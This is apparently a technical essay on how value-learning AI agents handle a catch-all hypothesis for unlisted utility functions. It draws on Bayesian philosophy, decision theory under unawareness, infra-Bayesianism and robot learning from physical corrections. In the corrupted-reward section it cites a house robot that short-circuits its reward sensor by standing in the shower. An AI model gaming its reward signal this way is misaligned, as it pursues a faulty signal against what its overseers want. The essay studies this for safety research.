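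They describe two ways to handle the catch-all when a new hypothesis arrives. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has a prior $\tau$ and a likelihood $x$, both left as symbols without numerical values. The agent splits $\tau$ between the new hypothesis and the smaller catch-all, then works out what the posteriors would have been had the new hypothesis been there from the start. The "silent" version drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on one of the current hypotheses being true. The agent gives the new hypothesis a posterior $p$ and multiplies the other posteriors by $1-p$. Both versions preserve the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities.

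An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. A shopping assistant assigns a prior of 0.6 to the hypothesis that its owner cares about price, 0.3 to the hypothesis that the owner cares about taste, and 0.1 to the catch-all. The owner then passes over a cheap, tasty walnut loaf and buys an expensive plain loaf. This purchase has a probability of 0.1 under the price hypothesis and 0.2 under the taste hypothesis. A programmer adds the hypothesis that the owner avoids nuts, under which the purchase has a probability of 0.8, and gives it a prior of 0.04 taken from the catch-all. The remaining catch-all has a prior of 0.06 and a likelihood between 0 and 1.

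| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0 | Posterior if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.60 | 0.1 | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| Taste | 0.30 | 0.2 | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| Avoids nuts (new) | 0.04 | 0.8 | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| Catch-all | 0.06 | unknown | 0% | 28.3% |

The new hypothesis ends up with a probability between about 15% and 21%. "Price" and "taste" are still as probable as each other, but the possible range for each has narrowed from 27–50% to 28–39%, because the programmer has replaced part of an unknown likelihood with a known one. An agent that follows the silent version reports the figures in the fourth column, which it would also get if the catch-all gave the purchase zero probability.

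The range is this narrow only because the catch-all has a definite and small prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn's formalism permits definite priors, but they don't recommend them. One reason is the philosopher John Earman's worry that if every new theory takes its prior from a fixed supply, later theories get less and less, until a newcomer has hardly any chance. With an indefinite prior $\tau$, the supply has no known limit. Wenmackers and Romeijn favor a hybrid, in which the agent stays silent while it gathers evidence and turns vocal whenever a new hypothesis appears. They found that the silent version leaves the new hypothesis's posterior so unconstrained that the old evidence might have no influence on it.

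### An endless supply of false hypotheses

An ordinary Bayesian's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the true hypothesis is among those considered. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) prove that an open-minded Bayesian's forecasts also converge once the true hypothesis has been proposed, provided that the number of new hypotheses has a finite bound. They also prove that convergence can fail if new hypotheses keep being added.

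The silent version can fail as follows. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent has this hypothesis on its list. Infinitely often, somebody proposes a hypothesis on which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it a posterior of 20%. Each time, the agent's probability for tails is at least 20%, when it should be 10%.

The hybrid version makes newcomers draw on a limited supply of prior probability, but Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this isn't enough to make it safe. They assume that the catch-all's prior has a definite value, since otherwise it limits nothing. Suppose the coin is fair, the agent has the true hypothesis on its list, and the catch-all still holds 1/4. The first newcomer takes half of that, the second takes half of what is left, and so on, so the supply never runs out. The tenth newcomer gets a prior of only 1/4,096, but whoever proposes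 it has seen all the tosses so far and has designed it to give exactly that sequence a probability of one. If 14 tosses have passed since the ninth newcomer arrived, and all the older hypotheses gave each of them a probability of one half, the likelihood of every older hypothesis is at most 1/16,384. The tenth newcomer is then at least four times as probable as all of them together. If it gives heads a probability of 90% on the next toss, the agent's own forecast of heads is at least 82%, although the coin is fair. The next tosses will lower the newcomer's probability, but an eleventh can take the lead in the same way 15 tosses later, a twelfth 16 tosses after that, and so on forever. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the danger is that later theories get too much probability, not too little, as Earman worried.

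This happens even though the true hypothesis keeps its positive prior throughout. Such a prior normally bounds the agent's log loss, but the bound holds only if the agent's forecasts include all the hypotheses from the first observation. Here, hypotheses added later gain probability by fitting earlier tosses, although the agent's forecasts for those tosses did not include them. So once the list of hypotheses can grow, a positive prior for the truth no longer guarantees good predictions.

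### The repair and its price

Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this by preventing newcomers from gaining probability from old data. In a preliminary version, the agent has a limited supply of posterior probability for newcomers, and no single newcomer may take more than a fixed share. In the final version, the agent still takes a newcomer's prior from the catch-all, but assumes that the newcomer would have predicted the past as well as the agent did. The newcomer's posterior on arrival therefore equals its prior. From the next observation on, Bayes' rule updates its probability according to how well it predicts. Sterkenburg and de Heide borrowed this method from online learning theory, where it is used to combine forecasts from experts who are sometimes absent.

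With this rule, the agent's probabilities for the next observation converge to the true ones with probability one, once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. The bound on log loss also holds again from that moment. If the true hypothesis receives probability 0.01 from the catch-all, the agent's extra loss from then on is at most about 6.6 bits, however many false hypotheses follow. The proof covers only forecasts one step ahead, but Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that it extends to all future events. They also treat the new hypotheses and the probabilities the agent gives them as a fixed function of the data, which they admit fits poorly with the idea of an open-ended inquiry.

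The repaired scheme gives a new hypothesis no credit for evidence seen before it was proposed. Suppose that after twenty evenings an engineer suggests to the laundry robot that the person cares about both the rug and quiet, and the robot takes 0.01 of probability from the catch-all for this hypothesis. What the robot saw on those evenings is about 550 times as probable under the new hypothesis as under "rug", whose prior was 0.3. Under the hybrid scheme, the new hypothesis is immediately ahead of "rug" by about 18 to 1. Under the repaired scheme, it starts at 1.1% and needs about 13 more evenings to catch up with "rug". Likewise, the food inspector's theory about the test strips would get no credit for the five positive results that suggested it.

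But the hybrid scheme would give even more credit to a worse hypothesis, that the person wanted to take exactly these routes on exactly these dates. Its likelihood is one, about 7,000 times that of the correct hypothesis. Value learners are especially vulnerable to such hypotheses, because for any record of behavior one can write down a utility function that rewards exactly that behavior. Only a very low prior would offset the perfect fit, and Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the choice of that prior to considerations outside their framework. The repair is therefore a reasonable default for a robot that can keep observing, but it has a serious drawback when observations are rare or the robot has to act soon.

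### Is the catch-all defective?

Shimony, Salmon, and Wenmackers and Romeijn all doubt that we can sensibly assign the catch-all a probability. De Canson disputes this in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, a paper on how people come to consider possibilities that had not occurred to them. In de Canson's running example, somebody who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems. Orthodox Bayesians hold the space of possibilities fixed, so some part of it must have represented "neither a novel nor poems" all along. Many philosophers consider such catch-all propositions defective and therefore reject orthodox Bayesianism. They argue that we don't know in any detail what a catch-all means, so we can't tell how it relates to the evidence and have no principled way to give it a probability.

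De Canson replies that one can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to spell out its content. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book is probably neither a novel nor poems. Physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors had to abandon have a reason to expect that their current theories will be abandoned too. Other propositions can also be hard to assess. A layperson who hears of two rival theories in fundamental physics may understand neither and have no idea which is more probable. This difficulty comes in degrees, and a rule against every proposition that is hard to assess would exclude most of what Bayesians want to reason about. On de Canson's view, people who become aware of short stories learn to distinguish possibilities that they had previously grouped together, rather than adding new ones.

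The reply succeeds against the claim that a catch-all can't have a reasonable prior, but Salmon's objection was that the likelihood on the catch-all is intractable. De Canson's quotation of him replaces "likelihood on" with "probability of". De Canson also discusses how catch-alls relate to evidence, but the examples mostly show how to judge whether the truth lies outside the listed hypotheses, and give less guidance on what to expect if it does.

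A track record might help a value learner set both the prior and the likelihood for the catch-all. If a company had put the shopping assistant into 100 homes, and its list of candidates had later turned out to be incomplete in 30 of them, a catch-all prior of 0.3 for the next home would be reasonable. The company could also look up how often those 30 owners had turned down a cheap and tasty loaf, and use that frequency as a rough likelihood. This supports de Canson's view that the problem is one of degree. But the records would not give the catch-all a utility for anything the assistant might buy, and without those utilities the assistant can't work out the expected value of its options.

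### Admitting a utility function without finding one

The catch-all hypothesis has positive probability as a set, but this doesn't determine the probability of any particular function in it. The true utility function gets its own weight only when somebody names it. Until then, the learner's mixture doesn't dominate the true hypothesis in any usable sense, because the part of the mixture that contains that hypothesis has no definite likelihood.

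The catch-all may also leave out hypotheses the designer wants in it. Wenmackers and Romeijn define it in terms of predictions, which suits science, but then two utility functions that predict the same behavior count as one hypothesis. Suppose the evidence consists only of laundry routes. A utility function that ranks every route as "rug" does, but assigns a very low utility to demolishing the nursery wall, counts as the same hypothesis as "rug", which is already on the list, so it is not in the catch-all. A designer can avoid this by defining the catch-all over utility functions directly, or by including choices about walls in the space of possible evidence, even if the robot will never observe one.

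The larger gap is that someone has to come up with the new candidate. Shimony insisted that his theory was not a logic of discovery. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to introduce a new hypothesis as external to their model, and Sterkenburg and de Heide take new hypotheses as given from outside. The inspector thought of her test strips because the results were so improbable under both of her hypotheses. A robot can't use low probability as a warning sign in quite the same way, because any long record of noisy choices is improbable. Even the true utility function gives the twenty laundry evenings a probability of only 0.00014. The robot would have to compare how well its best candidate predicts with how well that candidate should predict if it were true. This test could reveal that a candidate is missing, but it couldn't identify the missing candidate.

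In science, the same community proposes and tests theories, and a delay in proposing a theory usually does no harm. A shopping assistant depends on a programmer, or on its owner, to think of the nut allergy. Until someone does, the assistant reserves a 10% probability for "something else" and still buys walnut bread. Once someone proposes the allergy, the rule for dividing the catch-all gives it a probability of 15% to 21%, which is easily enough to stop the assistant from buying the bread if it also has information about how bad an allergic reaction is.

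## Choosing actions when a hypothesis assigns no utilities

The catch-all doesn't specify a utility for any loaf the shopping assistant could choose, because it includes utility functions that differ on every loaf. A low-probability catch-all would still be harmless if the assistant's choice stayed the same however the missing utilities were filled in.

### How far the catch-all can move a ranking

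Let $\varepsilon$ be the catch-all's weight when the learner has to act, and let $E(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ given that one of the listed candidates is true. Let $c(a)$ be the average utility that the functions in the catch-all give to $a$, which nobody knows. The total is

$$V(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,E(a) + \varepsilon\,c(a).$$

Suppose every utility lies between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and $E(a)$ is greater than $E(b)$. The catch-all does most to reverse this ranking when $c(a) = 0$ and $c(b) = 1$. Even then, $a$ stays ahead if $(1-\varepsilon)(E(a)-E(b))$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, which means

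$$E(a) - E(b) > \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11. Suppose the average utility under the listed candidates is 0.80 for buying the walnut loaf, 0.72 for the plain loaf and 0.60 for no bread. The walnut loaf's total is then at least 0.72 and the total for no bread is at most 0.64, so the catch-all can't reverse their order. It could reverse the order of the two loaves, because the plain loaf's total might be as high as 0.748 and the walnut loaf's as low as 0.72.

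The threshold rises quickly with the catch-all's weight, from 0.25 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ to 0.43 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 1 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where no ranking is safe. A low prior for the catch-all doesn't guarantee a low threshold, because $\varepsilon$ is a posterior weight and depends on the undefined likelihood. Some philosophers would give the catch-all a range of probabilities, an option that de Canson mentions, and then the top of the range sets the threshold.

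A ranking that passes this test can still be wrong. If the owner has a nut allergy, the walnut loaf is the worst of the three options, even though its lead over no bread was too large for the catch-all to reverse. The bound shows only that the expected-value calculation gives the same ranking whatever $c$ is. It also helps least when the learner has many options. An optimizer that searches thousands of plans will usually find many within 0.11 of the best, and the bound does not help it choose among them.

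### Three ways to fill in the missing utilities

The learner could assume that for every utility function $U$ in the catch-all, the mirror image $1-U$ is equally probable. Each such pair gives any action an average utility of 1/2, so the catch-all adds $\varepsilon/2$ to the expected utility of every action and does not affect how they rank. The ranking is also unaffected under any other distribution that gives all actions the same average utility.

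Assuming symmetry is a strong claim about people, even though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance, because it implies that an unlisted utility function is as likely to favor poisoning the owner as to oppose it.

A more cautious learner could represent its beliefs with a credal set, which in the theory of imprecise probability is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Credal sets are a simple way to represent Knightian uncertainty, which no single distribution can capture (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that natural axioms on preferences imply that a learner with a credal set should maximize worst-case expected utility. If the learner knows nothing about the functions in the catch-all, the worst case for any action is a function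 that gives it 0. The catch-all then adds zero to every action's total, so it again has no effect on the choice.

The learner could also keep the whole range of possible totals for each action, and prefer one action to another only if their ranges don't overlap. For the three options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the results are:

| Option | Listed candidates only | Symmetric | Worst case | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
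| Walnut loaf | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.720 | 0.720–0.820 |
| Plain loaf | 0.72 | 0.698 | 0.648 | 0.648–0.748 |
| No bread | 0.60 | 0.590 | 0.540 | 0.540–0.640 |

Under the symmetric and worst-case rules, the assistant buys the walnut loaf, as it would with no catch-all. With ranges, it can rule out going without bread but has no basis for choosing between the loaves. Its designer would have to add a tie-breaking rule. The obvious one is to go by the listed candidates, in which case the assistant again buys the walnut loaf.

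### Half of the worst possible regret

A more sophisticated rule for choosing actions wouldn't solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent whose observed rewards may be wrong. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent sees. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

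They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected total of true reward falls short of what the best policy would have collected. They prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\max_{\mu}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'}\max_{\mu}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi'),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible worlds and $\pi'$ over all policies. In other words, the worst-case regret of even the best policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

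The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. The corruption function also changes, so that the agent sees the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves the same. Suppose that over 100 steps in some world, the best policy would collect a total reward of 90 and the worst 20. In the mirror world, the best would collect 80 and the worst 10. An agent that collects $g$ in the original world collects $100-g$ in the mirror world, so its regrets are $90-g$ and $g-20$. These add up to 70, so at least one is 35 or more, which is half the worst policy's regret of 70. Applying the same argument to the world with the largest gap between best and worst gives the theorem.

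For example, if the robot stays in the shower, it does badly in the worlds where the shower's reward is an error. If it leaves to bake cakes, it does badly in the worlds where the cakes' reward is the error and the shower's is real.

One half is only a lower bound, and the worst-case regret can be much higher. In a one-off choice among $n$ options that the learner knows nothing about, any policy must give some option a probability of at most $1/n$. If that option is worth 1 and all the others 0, the regret is at least $1-1/n$. Choosing uniformly at random achieves this bound, which is one half for two options and 0.999 for a thousand.

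*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extends the result to learning from behavior. A person's behavior results from a reward function and a planner, which maps the reward function to behavior, including any errors. If any planner is possible, behavior is no better evidence of the reward function than an arbitrarily corrupted reward signal. The person who carries laundry through the kitchen might love noise and consistently fail to get it. A learner whose catch-all admits every utility function and doesn't restrict how people act on them faces the same problem whenever the truth lies outside its list.

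The theorem depends on there being no restrictions. Everitt and colleagues call it unsurprising because, if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They take the theorem as a reason to specify the assumed connection.

### A tolerable status quo

One possible assumption is that leaving things as they are is at least tolerable. Suppose every function in the catch-all gives the status quo a utility of at least $s$ and may give anything else 0. Under the worst-case rule, the catch-all then adds $\varepsilon s$ to the status quo and nothing to any other action. An action $a$ beats the status quo $q$ only if

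$$E(a) - E(q) > \frac{\varepsilon s}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the status quo is buying no bread, with $s = 0.5$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.06 and the assistant still buys the walnut loaf, which leads by 0.20. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.21 and the assistant buys nothing, which protects an owner with a nut allergy. But the assistant also refuses to buy the plain loaf, because the assumption separates the status quo from everything else without ranking the alternatives. To rank them, the designer would need another assumption, for example that a small change to the world can't make much difference to utility. That requires a way to measure how large a change is.

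People have arranged much of the status quo to suit themselves, which is some evidence that it is usually tolerable. But if someone's illness is getting worse, inaction may be the worst option under their utility function. It can also be unclear what the status quo is. If an assistant has a standing order for walnut bread, doing nothing could mean letting the order run or buying no bread.

Everitt and colleagues make a comparable assumption about reward signals. They suppose that the designers have made some states safe, such as those where the agent is back in the lab, and that at most a fixed number of the other states have corrupt rewards. They also consider the alternative assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but all their examples violate it. Even with safe states, and in easy environments where the agent can't get trapped and many states have high rewards,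 Bayesian agents that try to correct for the corruption can have nearly the maximum regret. Choosing at random among states with high observed rewards can do better, provided that states with truly high rewards greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

### An informative question

The learner could also assume that asking a person will be informative. Suppose that, under the functions in the catch-all, the utilities of the two loaves are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Either loaf then has an average utility of 1/2, but the better of the two has an average of 2/3. If one question to the owner revealed whether the truth is in the catch-all and, if so, which loaf is better, the answer would raise the assistant's expected utility from 0.770 to 0.787. The assistant should ask if doing so lowers utility by less than 0.017. The gain from an answer grows with the number of options,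 up to a limit of 0.05. The catch-all's distribution, which dropped out of the direct comparison, affects this decision because the assistant can act on what it learns.

These figures depend on how reliable the owner's answer is. If the owner picks the better loaf only 80% of the time, the gain falls to 0.010, and at 50% it disappears. An owner who hasn't discovered the allergy can't report it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that systematically misreads a supervisor's action in a certain state as a wish to stay there. More questions wouldn't help that agent, since it would misread the answers the same way. Everitt and colleagues also compare several sources of information about rewards and conclude that learning values from stories is among the safest because of how its feedback loop is structured.

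Assuming that answers are informative also partly specifies the catch-all hypothesis, because an answer is evidence only if the learner has some idea of how probable it is under different utility functions, including unlisted ones. These probabilities are easy to estimate for a question like "May I buy this loaf?", where a refusal means much the same thing whatever the reason for it. They are harder to estimate when the question is about a plan that the person doesn't understand.

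Whether a learner that follows the worst-case rule consults anyone can depend on how the utility functions are scaled. Its catch-all includes a function that gives every option 0, and no answer can improve the outcome under that function, so the learner may never ask. If the designer rescaled all the functions so that each gave its best available option a utility of 1, a fully informative answer would guarantee 1 instead of 0 from the catch-all. Asking would then be worth up to 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

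### Awareness of unawareness

The economic model in *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) does assign a utility to the unknown. It describes people who know that their actions may have consequences they can't imagine. The model adds an abstract consequence $x$, "none of the above", to the list of known ones. A state of the world specifies which consequence each action would have. With two medications, two known consequences (success and failure) and $x$, there are nine states. In four of them, neither medication has an unforeseen effect.

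The theory infers a person's beliefs and utilities from choices between bets, and someone must be able to settle the bets afterwards. A bet can therefore promise $x$, or "whatever turns up", only in states where something unforeseen happens. Karni and Vierø show that if a person's preferences over such bets satisfy a set of axioms, most of them close to those of standard expected utility theory, the person acts as if maximizing expected utility, with a definite probability for every state and a definite utility for $x$. The utility of $x$ reflects the person's attitude to the unknown, and is high if they are excited by it and low if they fear it.

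For example, let success have utility 1 and failure utility 0. Suppose a patient believes that an old medication has a 60% chance of success and no chance of an unforeseen effect. The patient believes that a new one has a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of failure and a 10% chance of an unforeseen effect, $x$. The old medication has expected utility 0.6 and the new one $0.7 + 0.1\,u(x)$. If the patient is indifferent between them, $u(x)$ is $-1$, so the patient considers an unforeseen effect worse than failure by as much as failure is worse than success. A patient who feared unforeseen effects more would take the old medication.

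The model helps choose between the medications because one is more likely than the other to produce a surprise. With a catch-all over utility functions, however, $\varepsilon$ is the same for both loaves, because whether the owner's true utility function is on the list doesn't depend on which loaf the assistant buys. If the unknown has a single utility $u$, the catch-all adds $\varepsilon u$ to both totals and again doesn't affect the choice.

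The utility of the unknown would therefore have to depend on the action. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) develops a model that allows this. In one of its examples, a person expects good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from artificial intelligence in warfare. Another example is sildenafil, which was being tested for a different condition when an unexpected side effect led to its main use, as Viagra. In the model, a person can distinguish several unknowns, such as "something good" and "something terrible". Outsiders can verify that a consequence was not on the list of known consequences, but not which of these unknowns it was for the person.

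Both models describe people, whose choices reveal their attitudes to the unknown. A machine's choices come from its design, so observing them would only reveal what the designer had put in. Someone, such as the designer, therefore has to supply $c(a)$ from outside, perhaps starting from a worry about having forgotten something. Karni and Vierø suggest that their theory also covers people who fear that they have overlooked a consequence they know about. But the axioms only make a person's choices consistent with one another, so the fear need not be accurate.

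Experience with earlier surprises would be a better basis. Suppose the company went back to the 30 homes where the assistant's list had turned out to be incomplete, and found that owners there rated walnut loaves at 0.3 on average and plain loaves at 0.6. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the walnut loaf's total for a new customer is 0.65 and the plain loaf's is 0.68, so the assistant now buys the plain one. This method requires only that the new customer resembles the earlier ones, but it can't help the assistant judge actions unlike those in the company's records, such as a plan no assistant has tried.

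In Karni and Vierø's theory, the probability of states with unforeseen consequences can fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery. Explorers who found unknown parts of the Earth left fewer to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up new questions. A designer who learns about a customer's nut allergy might conclude that the list was worse than it seemed, and increase the catch-all's weight even after removing the allergy from it.

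### Ignorance about what will happen

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) addresses a different kind of gap. It extends AIXI, the theoretical agent whose prior covers all computable environments, to utility functions other than a sum of rewards. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of the predictions of many programs, some of which may stop making predictions. No algorithm can identify and remove all such programs, so the mixture's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. Such an assignment of probabilities is called a semimeasure, and the missing amount is the semimeasure loss.

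A common interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose that one can equally well treat it as ignorance. The agent then considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. To calculate expected utility, they use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility function $u$ and a semimeasure $\nu$ is

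$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db.$$

The Choquet integral adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that utility is at least $b$. For an ordinary probability distribution, it equals the usual expected value. For a semimeasure of the kind they consider, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. Suppose the mixture gives probability 0.5 to an outcome worth 1 and 0.3 to an outcome worth 0.4, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. In the worst case, the missing 0.2 goes to the outcome worth 0.4, so the Choquet integral is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$.

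Their main example has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability one half before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its size. Always taking action 1 is worth $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$. If the missing probability is death, always taking action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3},$$

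so the agent should take action 1.

The answer can change if the missing probability represents ignorance. Rewards in this environment are always 1 or 2, so the worst continuation after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the Choquet integral for action 2 higher than 2/3. It comes to 4/3, so action 2 is the better choice. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would be 0 forever, the value of action 2 would fall back to 2/3, and action 1 would again be better. A pessimistic agent's choice can therefore depend on whether a reward that the environment never gives is counted as possible. A common alternative is to ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the probabilities of the rest, which raises the value of action 2 to 2.

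Another advantage of the Choquet integral is that, for a suitable utility function, a program can approximate the resulting values from below, although there may be no way to tell how close the approximation is. This isn't possible in general if we interpret the missing probability as the chance of death and allow negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify being pessimistic about it.

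Their agent doesn't know what will happen, but it has a definite utility function, so it knows which continuation is the worst. Pessimism can affect its choice between the two actions because action 2 leaves some probability unassigned and action 1 doesn't. With a catch-all over utility functions, the unassigned weight is the same for every action, and the learner can't tell a bad outcome from a good one.

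### Laws in place of complete hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning, builds its hypotheses from sets of distributions. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes its replacement, a "law", which assigns to each situation a closed, convex set of distributions and leaves open which of them applies. For instance, a law might require every second observation to be zero and put no restriction on the others. The agent evaluates a policy by its expected loss against an imaginary adversary, Murphy, who knows the policy and picks the most harmful distributions that the law permits.

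Laws can be very incomplete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a class in which each hypothesis recommends one action per state and makes a prediction only about that action. The prediction is a lower bound on the expected sum of the reward and some function of the next state.

The theory's guarantee concerns an agent's regret, which for a given law is the agent's worst-case loss minus the smallest worst-case loss any policy could achieve under that law. A class of laws is learnable if some policy's regret goes to zero for every law in the class as the agent gives more and more weight to the future. Suppose a law in such a class allows action A to fail between 20% and 40% of the time and action B between 0% and 50%. Action A has the better worst case, a 40% failure rate. If the real environment obeys this law, an agent that learns the class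 will fail at most about 40% of the time in the long run. The environment need not be among the agent's hypotheses, as long as it obeys one of the laws.

This target is weaker than the usual one in learning theory. Even if B never fails, the guarantee allows the agent to fail 40% of the time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* makes the same point about a related setting, where the learner is compared only with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees available so far "pretty weak". These guarantees don't cover environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

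They can also fail when things go unexpectedly well. An agent may know a law on which touching a hot stove burns its hand, and assume the worst about everything else. If it then has a long run of good luck that none of its laws explains, it is in a situation that Murphy would have prevented by doing harm. Such situations hardly affect the agent's regret under any of its laws, so the guarantee doesn't stop it from touching the stove.

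For a value learner, the theory's main limitation is that it assumes the agent knows its loss function in advance, even though it doesn't require a complete model of the world. One can include the loss in the agent's observations, so that a law can leave it partly unspecified. But then the agent has to trust those observations, and a house robot whose faulty sensor reports high reward in the shower will go back to standing there.

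## A robot that tests whether any of its hypotheses fits

A more modest use of the catch-all is to have a robot estimate, each time a person corrects it, how likely it is that none of its hypotheses explains the correction, and learn less when that seems likely. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues built a robot arm that does this. The formulas below follow their extension, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), which corrects some signs in the earlier formulas.

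### A push that changes the wrong weight

A robot arm is carrying a cup over a table, and a person pushes it away because it is too close to her body. Her push also lowers the arm slightly. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. A standard learner can explain the push only by using the features it has, so it concludes that she wants the cup nearer the table. It carries the cup lower for the rest of the task and does not learn to stay farther from her.

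The robot gives each trajectory $x$ a cost $\theta^\top\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ adds up the feature values along the trajectory and $\theta$ contains their weights. When the person applies a push $u_H$, the robot bends its planned trajectory $x_R$ in the direction of the push, which gives a new trajectory $x_D$. The standard learner then updates its weights by

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)\big),$$

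where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the push lowers the total distance to the table by 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cost of being far from the table rises by 0.1, whatever the reason for the push.

### Measuring wasted effort

Bobu and colleagues use the noisily rational model of choice, and assume that people also want to save effort:

$$P(u_H \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\left(\theta^\top\Phi(x_D) + \lambda\lVert u_H\rVert^2\right)}.$$

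This robot estimates $\beta$, which most learners fix in advance, and interprets a low value as a sign that its features can't explain what the person is doing. Ideally it would keep a joint posterior over $\theta$ and $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, a push has the same probability under every $\theta$, so it would leave the robot's beliefs about $\theta$ unchanged.

The joint calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so the robot estimates $\beta$ first. It looks for $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature values as the actual one. Among pushes with the same feature values, the term $\theta^\top\Phi$ is constant and cancels, so only effort matters. With an approximation for the normalizing integral, the log-likelihood of $\beta$ is, up to a constant,

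$$\frac{k}{2}\ln\beta - \beta\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

For example, suppose the arm can move only down or sideways, so $k = 2$, and let $\lambda = 1$. The robot's only feature is distance to the table. A person who wants the cup further from her body pushes 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. The gentlest push with the same effect on table distance is 1 unit straight down, so the wasted effort is $10 - 1 = 9$ and $\hat\beta$ is 0.11. Someone who wants the cup lower might push 3 units down and 0.5 sideways. The wasted effort is $9.25 - 9 = 0.25$, and $\hat\beta$ is 4.

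The estimate also depends on how hard people push. In this example, doubling the force of a push without changing its direction quadruples the wasted effort and divides $\hat\beta$ by four, so the robot has less confidence in a forceful correction than in a gentle one in the same direction.

### From confidence to a smaller update

To decide what counts as low, the robot uses a variable $E$, which is 1 if its features can explain the push and 0 if they can't. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes for which they knew the value of $E$, and fitted a distribution of $\hat\beta$ to each group. These distributions and a uniform prior on $E$ give $P(E \mid \hat\beta)$. The new update is

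$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\Gamma_1}{\Gamma_1 + \Gamma_0}\,\big(\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)\big), \qquad \Gamma_i = P(E{=}i \mid \hat\beta)\;P(\Phi(x_D) \mid \theta', E{=}i).$$

The fraction is the probability that the robot's features explain the push. If it is 1, the robot makes the standard update, and if it is 0, it leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose the fraction is 0.05 for the sideways push and 0.95 for the downward one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the sideways push changes the weight by 0.005 instead of 0.1, and the downward push changes it by 0.285 instead of 0.3. Because $\theta'$ appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically.

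The case $E = 0$ is a catch-all hypothesis with a specified prior and likelihood. Its prior is one half for every push, far above the small prior Savage had in mind. Its likelihood, which Barnard asked about, has two parts. The first is a distribution of $\hat\beta$ fitted to pushes that the robot could not explain. The second is an assumption that, in such cases, the new feature values scatter around the old ones in a bell curve with precision $\nu$. As $\nu$ goes to zero or to infinity, the bell-curve likelihood vanishes, and the robot treats every push as one it understands. Bobu and colleagues calibrate $\nu$ on their recorded pushes and list the lack of an automatic way to set it as a limitation. The pushes used to fit the distribution of $\hat\beta$ also cover only the few features they tested, so a push made for a quite different reason might not resemble them.

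### Tests with people

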